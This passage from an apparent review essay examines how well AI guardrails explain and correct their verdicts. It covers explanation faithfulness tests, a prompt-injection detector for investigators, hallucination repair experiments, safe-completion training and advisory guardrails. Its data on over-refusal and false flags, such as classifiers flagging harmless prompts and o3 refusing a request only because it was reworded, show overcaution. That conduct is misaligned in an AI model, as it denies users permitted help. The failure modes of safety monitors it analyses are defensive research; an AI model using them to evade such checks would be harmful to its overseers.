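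Islam and colleagues ran a similar test on ARBITER, the guardrail that writes a case for each verdict before choosing one. They deleted the first phrase in ARBITER's list of unsafe phrases, then the first two, the first three, and all of them, and measured how far the probability of an "unsafe" verdict fell. On AEGIS2.0, the average probability fell from 0.99 to 0.542 with one phrase deleted, 0.289 with two, 0.217 with three and 0.192 with all of them, an average fall of 0.69. Across nine combinations of training and test data, the average fall ranged from 0.296 to 0.699, with a mean of 0.531.

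The probability is more informative than F1 here because it shows partial changes. On WildGuardMix, after the researchers deleted every phrase that ARBITER cited, the average probability of "unsafe" was still 0.561. So either the remaining text was still fairly dangerous or the cited phrases left out a good part of what mattered. Again, there was no control with random deletions.

The test also covered only unsafe prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged. This leaves out false flags, where a developer most needs a faithful explanation. A test on correct flags gives some reason to expect that explanations of false flags are faithful too, but it doesn't show that they are.

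### Scoring written reasoning

Written reasoning is harder to test by deletion, so researchers have asked people to check it for consistency. Islam and colleagues had two annotators read ARBITER's reasoning on 200 AEGIS2.0 prompts, half of them safe. The written comparison of the two hypotheses supported the final verdict in about 85% of cases and the correct label in about 80%. The annotators agreed on 97.5% of both judgments, so the figures probably don't depend much on who read the reasoning.

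Islam and colleagues regard 85% as strong consistency, but in roughly one case in seven the reasoning did not support the verdict that followed. In those cases, an auditor reading the reasoning would misunderstand what ARBITER had decided or be unable to tell. Some of the mismatches may have occurred because the comparison's 40-token limit cut it off before it reached a conclusion.

LR-GUARD, the faster successor, replaces written reasoning with 32 extra tokens: 8 for the case that the prompt is safe, 8 for the case that it is unsafe, and 16 for comparing the two. The tokens have no meaning in ordinary language. During training, their internal representations come to resemble those of ARBITER's written reasoning, and a separate component learns to turn them back into ARBITER's text.

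Islam and colleagues compared the reconstructed text with what ARBITER had written about the same prompts. The two scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum. One annotator then checked 100 examples and found that the reconstruction kept the sense of the safe case in 89%, the unsafe case in 95%, the comparison in 84%, and all three in 72%. The reconstructed comparison agreed with LR-GUARD's own verdict in 85%.

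The similarity scores measure how closely LR-GUARD copies the reasoning of another model, ARBITER, and that reasoning may itself have been unfaithful. With a perfect score, an auditor who asked why LR-GUARD blocked a prompt would receive ARBITER's explanation word for word.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that the 32 tokens carry information that affects the verdict. The researchers replaced the tokens' internal values with values from another prompt of similar length. LR-GUARD on average became more confident in the correct verdict when the other prompt had the same label, and generally became less confident when it had the opposite label. The experiment didn't examine the reconstructed sentences, so it doesn't show whether they describe that information correctly.

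Reconstruction also takes time. When processing one prompt at a time, LR-GUARD took about 0.5 seconds to produce a verdict with its marked phrases and 2.8 seconds to produce the reasoning as well, compared with 9.8 seconds for ARBITER.

### Whether learning to explain improves detection

Training a guardrail to explain its verdicts might also make them more accurate, which would be a reason to do it even if nobody read the explanations. Islam and Surdeanu tested this by comparing LEG with a classifier built on the same encoder but trained only on safe and unsafe labels. The table shows how many points of verdict F1 LEG gained or lost relative to that classifier. The last column is for a large LEG model trained on the word labels but without the extra weights on mistakes.

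| Trained on | Tested on | Base model | Large model | Large model, no extra weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | −0.81 | +0.17 | +0.25 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | +0.60 | +2.33 | +2.89 |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | +10.45 | +8.74 | +7.20 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | +0.96 | +0.14 | −0.31 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | −0.36 | +0.66 | +1.40 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | −2.56 | +2.37 | +0.32 |
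| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | +5.77 | +2.20 | −2.00 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | +1.62 | +1.22 | −2.85 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | −7.90 | +4.07 | +3.91 |

The large model is ahead in all nine pairs, by 2.4 points on average, though several of the gains are smaller than the variation between training runs. The smaller base model is behind in four, including all three where the training and test prompts came from the same dataset. It did worst on ToxicChat, where it raised too many false flags. Islam and Surdeanu raised that score to 75% by adjusting the flagging threshold, but the label-only classifier scored 76.57% without any adjustment.

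The last column comes closest to testing the explanation labels alone. There, the large model is ahead in six pairs and behind in three, with an average gain of 1.2 points. These figures appear to come from single training runs, while the label-only scores are averages of three, so small differences mean little. I think the explanation labels probably help somewhat, and the extra weights explain part of the large model's clean sweep.

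The large LEG model also raised fewer false flags than its label-only counterpart on XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "how to kill a Python process?". This held for all three training sets. With WildGuardMix, LEG falsely flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts and the label-only model flagged 6.4%. Results for the base models were mixed. Both flagged 5.6% after training on WildGuardMix, but LEG flagged 6.8% against 12.4% after training on ToxicChat, and 40.0% against 38.8% after training on AEGIS2.0. Learning which words matter in context may well help with prompts like these, though less consistently in the smaller model.

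Wen and colleagues tested written explanations instead of marked words. Their guardrail, ThinkGuard, is Meta's Llama Guard 3 trained further on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. For each conversation, a larger model that already had the correct label wrote a critique justifying it. ThinkGuard learned to give the label and then the critique, while a second version of Llama Guard 3 learned from the labels alone.

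Across four benchmarks, ThinkGuard's average F1 was 74.8, against 72.3 for the label-only version. ThinkGuard was well ahead on ToxicChat (63.5 against 56.0) and WildGuardMix (78.7 against 73.8), but slightly behind on OpenAI's moderation benchmark and behind on BeaverTails (82.3 against 83.7), the dataset that supplied the training conversations. So the critiques seem to have helped more with unfamiliar material than with familiar material. The word labels had a similar effect on LEG's base model for most of the unfamiliar test sets. Wen and colleagues give no range across training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

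ThinkGuard reports 81.2% accuracy on BeaverTails, against 65.2% for the original Llama Guard 3. The label-only version of ThinkGuard reached 79.1%, so the critiques account for only about 2 points of the 16-point gain.

With 15,000 training examples, the model was more accurate on BeaverTails when it gave the label before the critique (81.2%) than after it (78.1%). A critique written after the label can't affect it, so any benefit from critiques in the label-first version must come from training, and an operator can keep that benefit while switching the critiques off. This is a good argument for using explanations to train guardrails, but not for showing them to anyone.

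ARBITER does write its reasoning first, but its results are hard to separate from the effect of a change in training. Ordinary training weights every target token equally, so ARBITER's verdict of one or two tokens would count for very little beside reasoning of up to 88 tokens. Islam and colleagues therefore average the errors separately within the reasoning, the verdict, the marked phrases and the formatting, and add the averages using chosen weights.

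With this method, ARBITER beat a version without reasoning that had ordinary training in eight of nine pairs of training and test data. When the researchers gave ordinary training to the version that argues both sides, it did worse than the one without reasoning in eight of the nine pairs, and a version with a simple chain of reasoning did worse in all nine. They don't report a version without reasoning that had the new training, so the gain could come from the reasoning, the training method, or both. ARBITER was also slower, taking 0.664 seconds per prompt compared with 0.067 for a guardrail without reasoning.

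Islam and colleagues report that LR-GUARD, which writes no reasoning before its verdict, had a higher verdict F1 than ARBITER in six of nine pairs. This result makes it less likely that the written reasoning itself is what helps. ARBITER's reasoning was still useful as training material, much like ThinkGuard's critiques.

### Asking people to rate explanations

In *Prompt Inject Detection with Generative Explanation as an Investigative Tool*, Pan, Wong and colleagues (2025), who work for a Singapore government agency, focused more on the people who would read the explanations. These were security investigators, who must pick out prompt injections from a large volume of mostly harmless prompts. A prompt injection is an input written to manipulate a language model into doing something its operator doesn't want. The researchers asked small Llama models from Meta to classify prompts as offensive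 or benign and explain how they decided, before and after further training on ToxicChat.

Three raters, all AI researchers and one also a security researcher, then read the responses to ten prompts, six benign and four offensive. They judged whether each explanation listed the factors behind the verdict, used subjective or biased criteria, gave examples, and was misleading, for instance by arguing for a wrong label. The models without further training often gave no explanation. The models with further training usually gave acceptable explanations, though a few were subjective or misleading and only a few included examples.

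Ten prompts are too few to estimate how often explanations mislead. If one in ten explanations were misleading, a sample of ten would include no misleading ones about a third of the time. Pan and colleagues also had the raters read only responses with a valid classification, which seems to mean a correct one. That makes the question about misleading explanations much less useful, since a model is most likely to argue for a wrong label when it has chosen one. The sample left out persuasive explanations of false flags, which are probably the worst case for an investigator.

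The raters also had no investigation to carry out. Pan and colleagues conclude that the explanations could speed up the work, but they didn't time anyone or count the mistakes people made with and without explanations, and they propose a more thorough evaluation next. The tests of LEG, ThinkGuard, ARBITER and LR-GUARD didn't involve investigating flags either. An investigator with 500 flags to check might find the real attacks sooner if each flag came with marked words or a short reason, but might also spend longer on each flag or accept false ones because the reasons sounded sensible. An explanation F1 of 80 would be compatible with any of these outcomes.

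## What correction without explanation fixes and damages

Mulakkayala and colleagues ran the fullest test of correction alone, a repair experiment in which nobody receives a reason for a flag. It starts from the 916 answers that their detector flagged in RAGTruth, a human-annotated benchmark. Of these, 578 put structured data into prose, 204 summarise a text and 134 answer a question.

### How the repairs work

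Software first splits the answers into 7,926 claims using fixed rules. A language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, then checks whether the source supports each claim, and the software turns the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" into a score, much as Wildflare GuardRail does. Claims that score at least 0.50 stay as they are, and the other 3,014 go to repair.

The researchers compare the unchanged answers with versions in which the system deletes, replaces or rewrites the low-scoring claims. It replaces a claim with the piece of source text that overlaps most with it, and uses a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, for rewriting. The claim checker produces only a number, so Qwen rewrites claims without a written reason for the flag. In contrast, the rewriting model in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also received feedback on individual words.

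Before new text goes into the answer, the software rejects numbers, dates and names that don't occur in the source, and the claim checker scores the edited text again. If a rewrite fails, the software tries a replacement, and if that fails too, it deletes the claim. In the rewriting version, 913 rewrites and 459 replacements passed, and the software deleted the remaining 1,642 claims, so the results for "rewriting" describe a system that deletes more claims than it rewrites.

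The checker flagged this claim from a summary and gave it a score of 0.00: "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the possible 15-year sentence but not the arrest date. Because the splitting rules had left both facts in one claim, deletion removes the supported fact along with the unsupported one. Replacement copies "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison" from the source, and rewriting produces "She could face 15 years in prison".

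### How much unsupported content the repairs removed

Three language models then checked every version against its source. The table shows the percentage of the 916 answers in which each model found at least one hallucination.

| Judge | Unchanged | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
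| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

Deletion reduced the figure by 39.19 points according to Qwen, 26.09 according to Llama and 4.26 according to Gemma. Rewriting reduced it by 28.38, 20.85 and 1.53 points, respectively. All three judges ranked the versions in the same order, although the difference between replacement and rewriting was small enough under Llama to be due to chance.

The order is much better established than the size of the gains. Before any repair, the judges found hallucinations in 74.4%, 78.4% and 97.7% of the 176 answers that the human annotators had considered clean. Gemma flagged nearly every answer, which left little room for a repair to improve its verdict. Qwen had also chosen the claims to repair, so if it wrongly considered a claim unsupported, it would count the claim's removal as an improvement. Llama had not chosen the claims and still found a substantial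 drop in hallucinations, but its verdicts on the original answers agreed with the human labels even less than Qwen's did (a kappa of 0.203 against 0.317).

The scoring also ignores partial repairs, so an answer with three hallucinations still counts as a failure after two are removed. It favors deletion, because a shorter answer gives a judge fewer claims to object to, and an empty answer would score perfectly. The experiment doesn't test deleting the same number of claims at random, so part of the gain from deletion may come simply from the answers being shorter. Mulakkayala and colleagues themselves warn that a repair system can look "arbitrarily good" on such a measure by deleting more.

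### What the repairs cost

Deletion kept 64.3% of the text on average, and rewriting kept 80.1%. The losses depended partly on the task. At the 0.50 threshold, 49.6% of the claims in question-answering responses went to repair, compared with 34.3% in summaries. The checker's median confidence score was 0.562 for question-answering responses and 0.971 for summaries. A threshold that suits one task may therefore remove a lot of sound material from another.

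A correction can count as kept text even when it changes the meaning. One claim about a restaurant was "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." The replacement method found a source sentence with some overlap and produced "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." This turned praise for the atmosphere into a complaint about the menu, but it passed the test because the source supports it, and the retention figures include it as kept text. Rewriting did better here, producing "The ambiance is classy and casual."

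The software also edited answers that the annotators had judged clean. The detector wrongly flagged 176 of these, and the software edited 147 of the 176 (83.5%). Across all 176, deletion kept 74.6% of the text and rewriting kept 90.0%. The detector correctly passed the other 1,581 clean answers, which the software left unchanged, so the whole system edited about 8% of the clean answers in the test set. At that rate, a company with a million clean answers a month would change about 80,000 of them.

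The claim checker caused many of these edits. Of the 6,921 claims that could be matched to the annotations, it flagged 2,584. 1,035 of these flags were right and 1,549 were false, for a precision of 0.401 and a recall of 0.858. This is better than flagging at random, which would have had a precision of about 0.17 because only 17% of the claims overlapped a marked passage. But the checker also flagged 27% of the claims that the annotators had left unmarked, which exposed those claims to deletion or rewording.

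### Whether the false flags were really false

RAGTruth's annotators missed many hallucinations, so some of these 1,549 flags may have been right. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that when annotators rechecked 408 of the benchmark's answers, the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then re-examined a larger part of the benchmark and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels show. The 408 answers included no data-to-text answers, which make up most of the repair experiment, so we can't assume the tenfold rise applies there. Still, because of the missed hallucinations, nobody can tell from the original labels how many of the edits to "clean" answers did damage, as Mulakkayala and colleagues acknowledge.

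*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* gives firmer evidence, because the researchers audited every first-round flag by hand. They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 rewrote any rejected claims, and the check was repeated for up to three rounds. Over three runs with four ways of searching the guidelines, the checker rejected 606 claims in the first round, but only 284 of them contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 were consistent with the guidelines, 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines.

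Many of the rejected claims were repeats, so the researchers grouped them into 160 distinct ones. A practising doctor confirmed all 59 distinct hallucinations, and the system fully corrected 38 of them. The checker had also rejected 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines. Rewriting turned 15 of these into errors and weakened another 17. GPT-5.4 was told to fix claims that needed no correction, so it could either introduce an error or soften the claim until it passed the check.

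The researchers counted 49 genuine errors in the final answers, 17 of which (35%) came from correction itself. By their count, correction still did more good than harm, and only 32 of 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained genuine errors. That figure probably understates how often a reader would meet an error, because it covers only claims that the checker still rejected at the end. The doctor reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. Weighted to represent all accepted claims, the estimated error rate was 3.2% per claim, and a single answer contains several claims.

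A better checker would prevent some of the damage. When the researchers repeated the checks with GPT-5.4, it did not flag 45.5% of the instances in which correction had introduced an error. Claims that the original checker accepted but GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for a random sample of claims that both accepted, though the first figure is based on only 11 claims. A system could use disagreements between checkers to decide which edits a person should review, without explaining any of the edits.

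Language models also tend to change correct text in tasks other than hallucination repair. *CLFEC* (2026) tested models on correcting both language and facts in Chinese professional writing. With one method of supplying reference material, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.15 edits per 100 characters in paragraphs without errors, nearly as many as the 1.29 it made in paragraphs with a mixture of errors. A version that worked as an agent made far fewer unnecessary edits.

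### The reader who isn't told

When a system silently corrects an answer, the reader benefits from every hallucination it removes. The reader of the summary doesn't see an arrest date that may be invented, and doesn't need to know it was ever there. But if the system corrects by deleting, the same reader also loses the 15-year sentence and has no way to discover that the source mentions one.

The loss can be more practical. One answer in the experiment explained how to change a computer setting and told the user to scroll to the "Default browser" section, which the source calls "Web browser". Rewriting fixed the name, but deletion removed the step, so a user following the shortened instructions could get stuck without knowing that a step was missing. With a short notice there, the user would at least know to consult the source. In the restaurant example, the user wouldn't even see a gap,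 because a fluent sentence about the menu replaced the one about the atmosphere.

Silent correction also prevents readers from catching false flags. A cardiologist who saw only the final text would have no particular reason to check a dosage threshold that the system had changed. This supports showing the edit and the original wording and, less directly, giving a written reason.

None of this shows that readers are worse off overall with silent correction. Some might prefer a shorter answer they can rely on. Mulakkayala and colleagues had no readers in their experiment, and they didn't measure whether the repaired answers were complete, useful or fluent. They also didn't compare silent edits with marked or explained ones, so their results can't show how much of the damage readers would notice if the system told them about the edits. A notice wouldn't make the claim checker more precise, and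 the deleted sentence would still be missing unless the reader could restore it.

### Safe answers in place of refusals

For harmful requests, the equivalent of repairing an output is giving a safe answer instead of refusing or complying in full. The main work on this concerns training the model itself, so it is only indirect evidence about a separate guardrail. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier models learned to comply or refuse depending on the apparent intent of the request. Safe-completion training instead rewards a model based on what its answer contains.

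The difference shows in how two OpenAI models answered a request for the electrical values needed to ignite a firework composition remotely. The earlier model, o3, worked out the figures in full. When the researchers reworded the request to sound more suspicious, o3 refused in a single sentence, although the information requested was the same. GPT-5 responded to the original request by withholding the figures, pointing to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offering to draft a checklist for suppliers.

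During training, one model scores each answer for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A full answer to a dangerous request might have an h of 1 and an s of 0, which gives no reward. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might have an h of 0.1 and an s of 1, for a reward of 0.1. A safe answer with some useful guidance might get 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as it can without breaking the policy. OpenAI also changed the policy on illicit behaviour, which now depends on whether the answer would make the harm materially easier rather than on whether the user was asking for advice on wrongdoing.

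Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and used other language models to grade the answers. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer than the refusal-trained one on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. On a scale from 1 to 4, its safe answers were slightly more helpful for dual-use and harmless prompts and more than one point more helpful for malicious ones. In the second pair, the reasoning version of GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but these two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

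Mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models that differed only in safety training were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, broadly confirmed the graders' results on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. For the first pair of models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models, but the first comparison is well controlled and is reasonable evidence that replacing refusals with safe answers can make a model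 more helpful without making it less safe.

The safe-completions experiment is weaker evidence for correction without explanation. The helpfulness score used in training explicitly rewards "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", and OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for the public, describes GPT-5's reply about fireworks as explaining why it cannot fully comply. In the tests, a refusal that educates the user about safety gets 2 points for helpfulness, compared with 1 for a bare refusal. Much of the gain on malicious prompts could therefore come from adding a reason or a warning to the refusal, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the value of the safe information. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a later method for steering a model's answers that goes further in this direction by keeping the refusal and adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

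A model can also give general information and leave out the dangerous detail without saying so. This partial compliance is the nearest equivalent to a silent correction, and whether users like it is a separate question from whether it is safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version. On the dual-use versions, the grading model rated 58.14% of the high-level answers that stayed on the requested topic as unsafe, compared with 52.06% of direct answers. High-level answers can reveal a weak point or a strategy without giving step-by-step instructions. When the tested model changed the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, only 18.65% of answers were rated unsafe.

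The models may have given high-level answers more often to the more dangerous requests, so the similar figures for high-level and direct answers don't show that leaving out detail has no benefit. The grading was also imprecise on dual-use prompts. The grader's harm scores there differed from human scores by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 between one human and the others. Still, the gap between 58% and 19% is probably too large for grading errors alone to explain.

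Wording also made a considerable difference. Uppaal and colleagues gave the models each dual-use request in five phrasings, and on average the models answered all five safely in only 53.24% of cases. In another 25.37%, they answered some phrasings safely and others unsafely. The tests included GPT-5.4, a successor to the GPT-5 model that Yuan and colleagues had trained. When Uppaal and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal.

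## Whether a reason helps a model repair its answer

In the repair experiment by Mulakkayala and colleagues, the rewriting model received unsupported claims without being told what was wrong with them, and the software deleted more than half of them. A model that knew more about the fault might repair more claims and lose fewer. Testing this requires running the same repair with and without the extra information. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* comes close to such a test. It presents RAGLens, a hallucination detector from the University of Virginia, and compares a bare warning with one that also lists the suspect words.

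### How RAGLens marks suspect words

RAGLens uses a language model's internal numbers rather than its written opinion. The model, here Meta's Llama2-7B, reads the question, the source and the finished answer, and one of its layers produces a list of numbers at each token of the answer. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder converts this into a list 32 times as long, in which only 192 entries are active at each token. The longer list is easier to interpret because each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content. For example, a feature in a newer model, Llama3.1-8B, responds to numbers and times that the source doesn't support, such as "at the age of 34" when the source gives no age.

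For each feature, the software records the highest value anywhere in the answer. It keeps the 1,000 features that best predict whether human annotators found a hallucination, turns each value into a contribution to the verdict, and adds up the contributions:

score = b + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f₁₀₀₀(z₁₀₀₀)

Here z₁ is the highest value of the first feature, f₁ is a curve fitted to the annotated answers, and b is a constant. A higher score means a hallucination is more likely. Because the score is a sum, the software can pick out the features that raised it most. The marked words are the tokens where those features were active.

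The marks come from the same numbers as the verdict, so they are more likely to be faithful than a reason a model writes afterwards. But they don't always fall on the error. The feature for unsupported numbers is active on "of" in "at the age of", just before the invented age, and the researchers report that the distance between the active token and the false one varies. A model repairing the answer could probably handle a gap of one word, but a larger gap might lead it to change the wrong phrase.

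The researchers also tried to prevent the error by changing the feature's value while Llama3.1-8B was writing. With the value at 0, the model continued "at the age of" with "25", and with the value at 20, it wrote "an unspecified age". This would correct the model without sending it a message. But some features become active only once the false word is in the answer, which is too late to prevent it. The main repair test therefore used written feedback on finished answers.

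### A warning with and without marked words

RAGLens checked 450 answers that Llama2-7B had written for the RAGTruth benchmark, and the researchers asked Llama2-7B to revise its own output. One message said only that there were hallucinations and asked for a revision. The other added that they were "especially on the following spans" and listed the marked words. Neither message gave a reason. Three language models then judged all the answers, and two people judged 45 of them. The table shows how many answers each judge found to contain a hallucination, calculated from the published percentages.

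| Judge | Answers judged | Original | After a bare warning | After a warning with marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 450 | 197 (43.78%) | 190 (42.22%) | 176 (39.11%) |
| GPT-4o | 450 | 170 (37.78%) | 164 (36.44%) | 154 (34.22%) |
| o3 | 450 | 290 (64.44%) | 272 (60.44%) | 265 (58.88%) |
| People | 45 | 32 (71.11%) | 28 (62.22%) | 25 (55.56%) |

Marked words fixed more answers than the bare warning according to every judge, but the difference was only 14, 10 and 7 answers out of 450 for the model judges and 3 out of 45 for the human judges. Most of the faulty answers stayed faulty with either kind of feedback. The judges' counts also differ on whether the warning or the marked words contributed more. By Llama3.3-70B's count, the bare warning removed 7 faulty answers and the marked words another 14, while by o3's count the warning removed 18 and the marked words another 7.

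It is hard to say whether gaps this small are due to chance, because the paper gives only totals, not results for each answer. The 14-answer gap under Llama3.3-70B would be unlikely to arise by chance if 14 answers were clean only with marked words and none were clean only with the bare warning. But chance could easily produce the same gap if 50 answers were clean only with marked words and 36 only with the bare warning. The human result is weak even on the most favourable reading, since three differences would all point the same way by chance one time in four. The two people also agreed on only 78.3% of their judgments. The agreement among the three models adds some support, but less than three separate experiments would, because the models all evaluated the same revisions.

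A separate check with a RAGLens detector built on Llama3.1-8B found that 29 answers went from hallucinated to clean after the bare warning and 36 did after the warning with marked words. These figures leave out answers that went from clean to hallucinated, which the judges' totals include. A second RAGLens detector is also an awkward choice of judge, because the repairing model had just received a list of words that this kind of detector flags. The model could remove those words and pass the check without making the rest of the answer better supported. The researchers also don't report how much of the original text the repaired answers kept. Deletion tends to remove more hallucinations, but also more sound text, than rewriting does, so the marked words may have helped partly by making the model cut more.

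Llama2-7B, a model from 2023, is poor at finding its own mistakes. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step about whether RAGTruth answers were faithful to their sources, it had an AUC of 0.48. AUC is the probability that a method gives a hallucinated answer a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A RAGLens detector that used Llama2-7B's internal features reached 0.88. If the model can't find the error by reading, a bare warning helps it very little, but a list of suspect words shows it where the error may be. A newer model that could check its answer against the source would probably need the list less, though it might also make better use of it than Llama2-7B did.

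The warnings were sometimes false as well. On Llama2-7B's RAGTruth answers, RAGLens had a balanced accuracy of 75.8%, which is the average of its accuracy on hallucinated answers and its accuracy on clean ones. When it flags a clean answer, the message describes an error that doesn't exist, and the marked words point the model to text that should stay as it is. The cardiology repair system described earlier turned correct claims into errors after false flags like these. The RAGLens results don't show how often false flags led to new errors, or how many of the 450 answers the detector flagged.

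### Where the fault is and why it is one

Marking words in an output shows a model where an error is without explaining what is wrong. For an invented detail, the location may be enough. One summary in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* states that soldiers' eligibility for a medal runs from "January 1, 2021", but the news article it summarizes gives no year. If the year is marked, a model can delete it, which makes the sentence correct.

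Other errors are harder to repair from a mark alone. In another example, the question is how to tell the temperature of water with a candy thermometer. One source passage gives 235–240 degrees Fahrenheit for the soft ball stage, and another gives 245–250 for the firm ball stage, but the answer gives 245–250 for the soft ball stage. Both the figure and the stage name appear in the sources, so a model given only a mark on "245–250" might find that figure in the second passage and leave it unchanged. It might also delete the figure or replace it with another wrong one. The reason "that range belongs to the firm ball stage" would identify the kind of mistake without supplying the right figure.

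RAGLens could have supplied part of such a reason. The researchers had GPT-5 write short descriptions of individual features, and it described the one active in both of these examples, roughly, as detecting exact numbers the source doesn't support. They tested one description, for the feature that responds to unsupported ages, by having GPT-5 use it to predict how active the feature would be in 24 new examples. The predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the real values, so the description was useful but far from exact. A third message could have listed the marked words with these descriptions, but the repair test had only two messages. The test therefore gives weak evidence that location helps a repairing model, and no evidence about whether reasons help.

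### A repairer that receives written reasons

The repairing model in Wildflare GuardRail receives a written reason. It is a fine-tuned version of Fox-1, which has 1.6 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many as Llama2-7B. Han and colleagues trained it on 8,000 question-answering examples and 8,000 dialogue examples from HaluEval, a dataset that pairs hallucinated answers with correct ones.

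The reported repair rate of 80.7% comes from a test on 100 question-answering records. An automatic detector from the company Vectara judged whether the new answers were consistent with the question, the source and the correct answer. But 80.7% can't be a share of exactly 100 records, so it must be a share of some other total, which the paper doesn't give. For example, 46 out of 57 rounds to 80.7%. If the total was 100 or less, chance alone could move the rate by about eight points or more in either direction.

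A bigger problem is that Han and colleagues don't report results for a repairer that isn't given the reason. In the "Highwire" example, the model might get to 1962 just by rereading the two-sentence source, or by copying the year from the written reason. Either would count as a successful repair without showing that the model had used an explanation of the fault. Leaving the reason out of the prompt wouldn't be a fair comparison, because this repairer was trained with reasons. Han and colleagues would need to train a second repairer on the same examples without them.

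The reasons may also be wrong. The detector that writes them gave the correct verdict on 78% of its test examples, and Han and colleagues don't report how often its reasons were correct. A repairer that has learned to rely on the reason could produce a worse answer with a wrong reason than with none. If the "Highwire" reason gave 1972 as the year the band formed, the repairer might write 1972 even though the source has 1962.

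These results don't show that written reasons work better than marked words, even though the figure of 80.7% is far higher than the RAGLens result, where the number of faulty answers fell by about 11% with marked words (from 197 to 176), according to Llama3.3-70B. Many of Wildflare's test answers probably depend on a single fact, as the "Highwire" answer does, while a RAGTruth answer can be a paragraph or longer and still counts as faulty if any error remains. Wildflare's repairer was also trained on thousands of examples, while Llama2-7B had no special training in repair.

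### Advice before the answer

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, give the model an explanation before it answers. Their guardrail, GuardAdvisor, checks the user's query. An ordinary guardrail would block a query that it considered harmful, but GuardAdvisor puts a risk label and a short explanation in front of the query and sends the whole text to the model:

advised prompt = [risk label; explanation] + query

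If the model has already started answering, it restarts with the advised prompt. GuardAdvisor also gives advice on some harmless queries that models tend to handle badly. A request for live weather raises an "honesty" concern, because the model may lack current data and make up a forecast. A query full of typing errors or odd spacing raises a "robustness" concern.

Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without advice from GuardAdvisor, GPT-4o, or GPT-4o-mini itself. The table shows how often each version won, leaving out ties.

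| Adviser | Robustness: advised answer won | Robustness: original won | Honesty: advised answer won | Honesty: original won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 63.11% | 34.29% | 68.79% | 28.03% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.11% | 52.16% | 64.02% | 33.60% |
| GPT-4o | 39.48% | 59.08% | 54.47% | 44.14% |

GuardAdvisor's advice clearly helped. GPT-4o's advice did more harm than good on the garbled queries, even though GPT-4o classified queries slightly more accurately than GuardAdvisor (91.40% versus 90.52% on average). So an accurate guardrail can still write explanations that make another model's answers worse.

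It is less clear which part of GuardAdvisor's advice helped. For a question about "O B J E C T S" on a table, an explanation in its training data points out the unusual spacing, then restates the question in normal spelling. If GuardAdvisor does the same in use, GPT-4o-mini may simply have benefited from a cleaner question. The "Highwire" reason raises the same difficulty. This is less of a problem for the honesty results, but a label such as "honesty concern" might have been enough to make the model admit its limits. The main experiments compare full advice with no advice, and the ablation, which tests changes to one part of the system at a time, varies GuardAdvisor's training data and not the content of the advice. Neither includes a version with the label alone.

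Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for explanations in an appendix. A model that receives a label and an explanation can ignore the explanation, so its best possible result is at least as good as with the label alone. This is correct for an ideal decision-maker that makes the best use of everything it receives, but real models don't. GPT-4o-mini had more information when GPT-4o advised it than when it received only the garbled query, yet its answers were more often worse.

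The same appendix compares the safety of advising with the safety of blocking. If β is the highest probability that the model gives a forbidden answer in spite of the advice, then

risk with advice ≤ risk with blocking + β × share of queries labelled harmful

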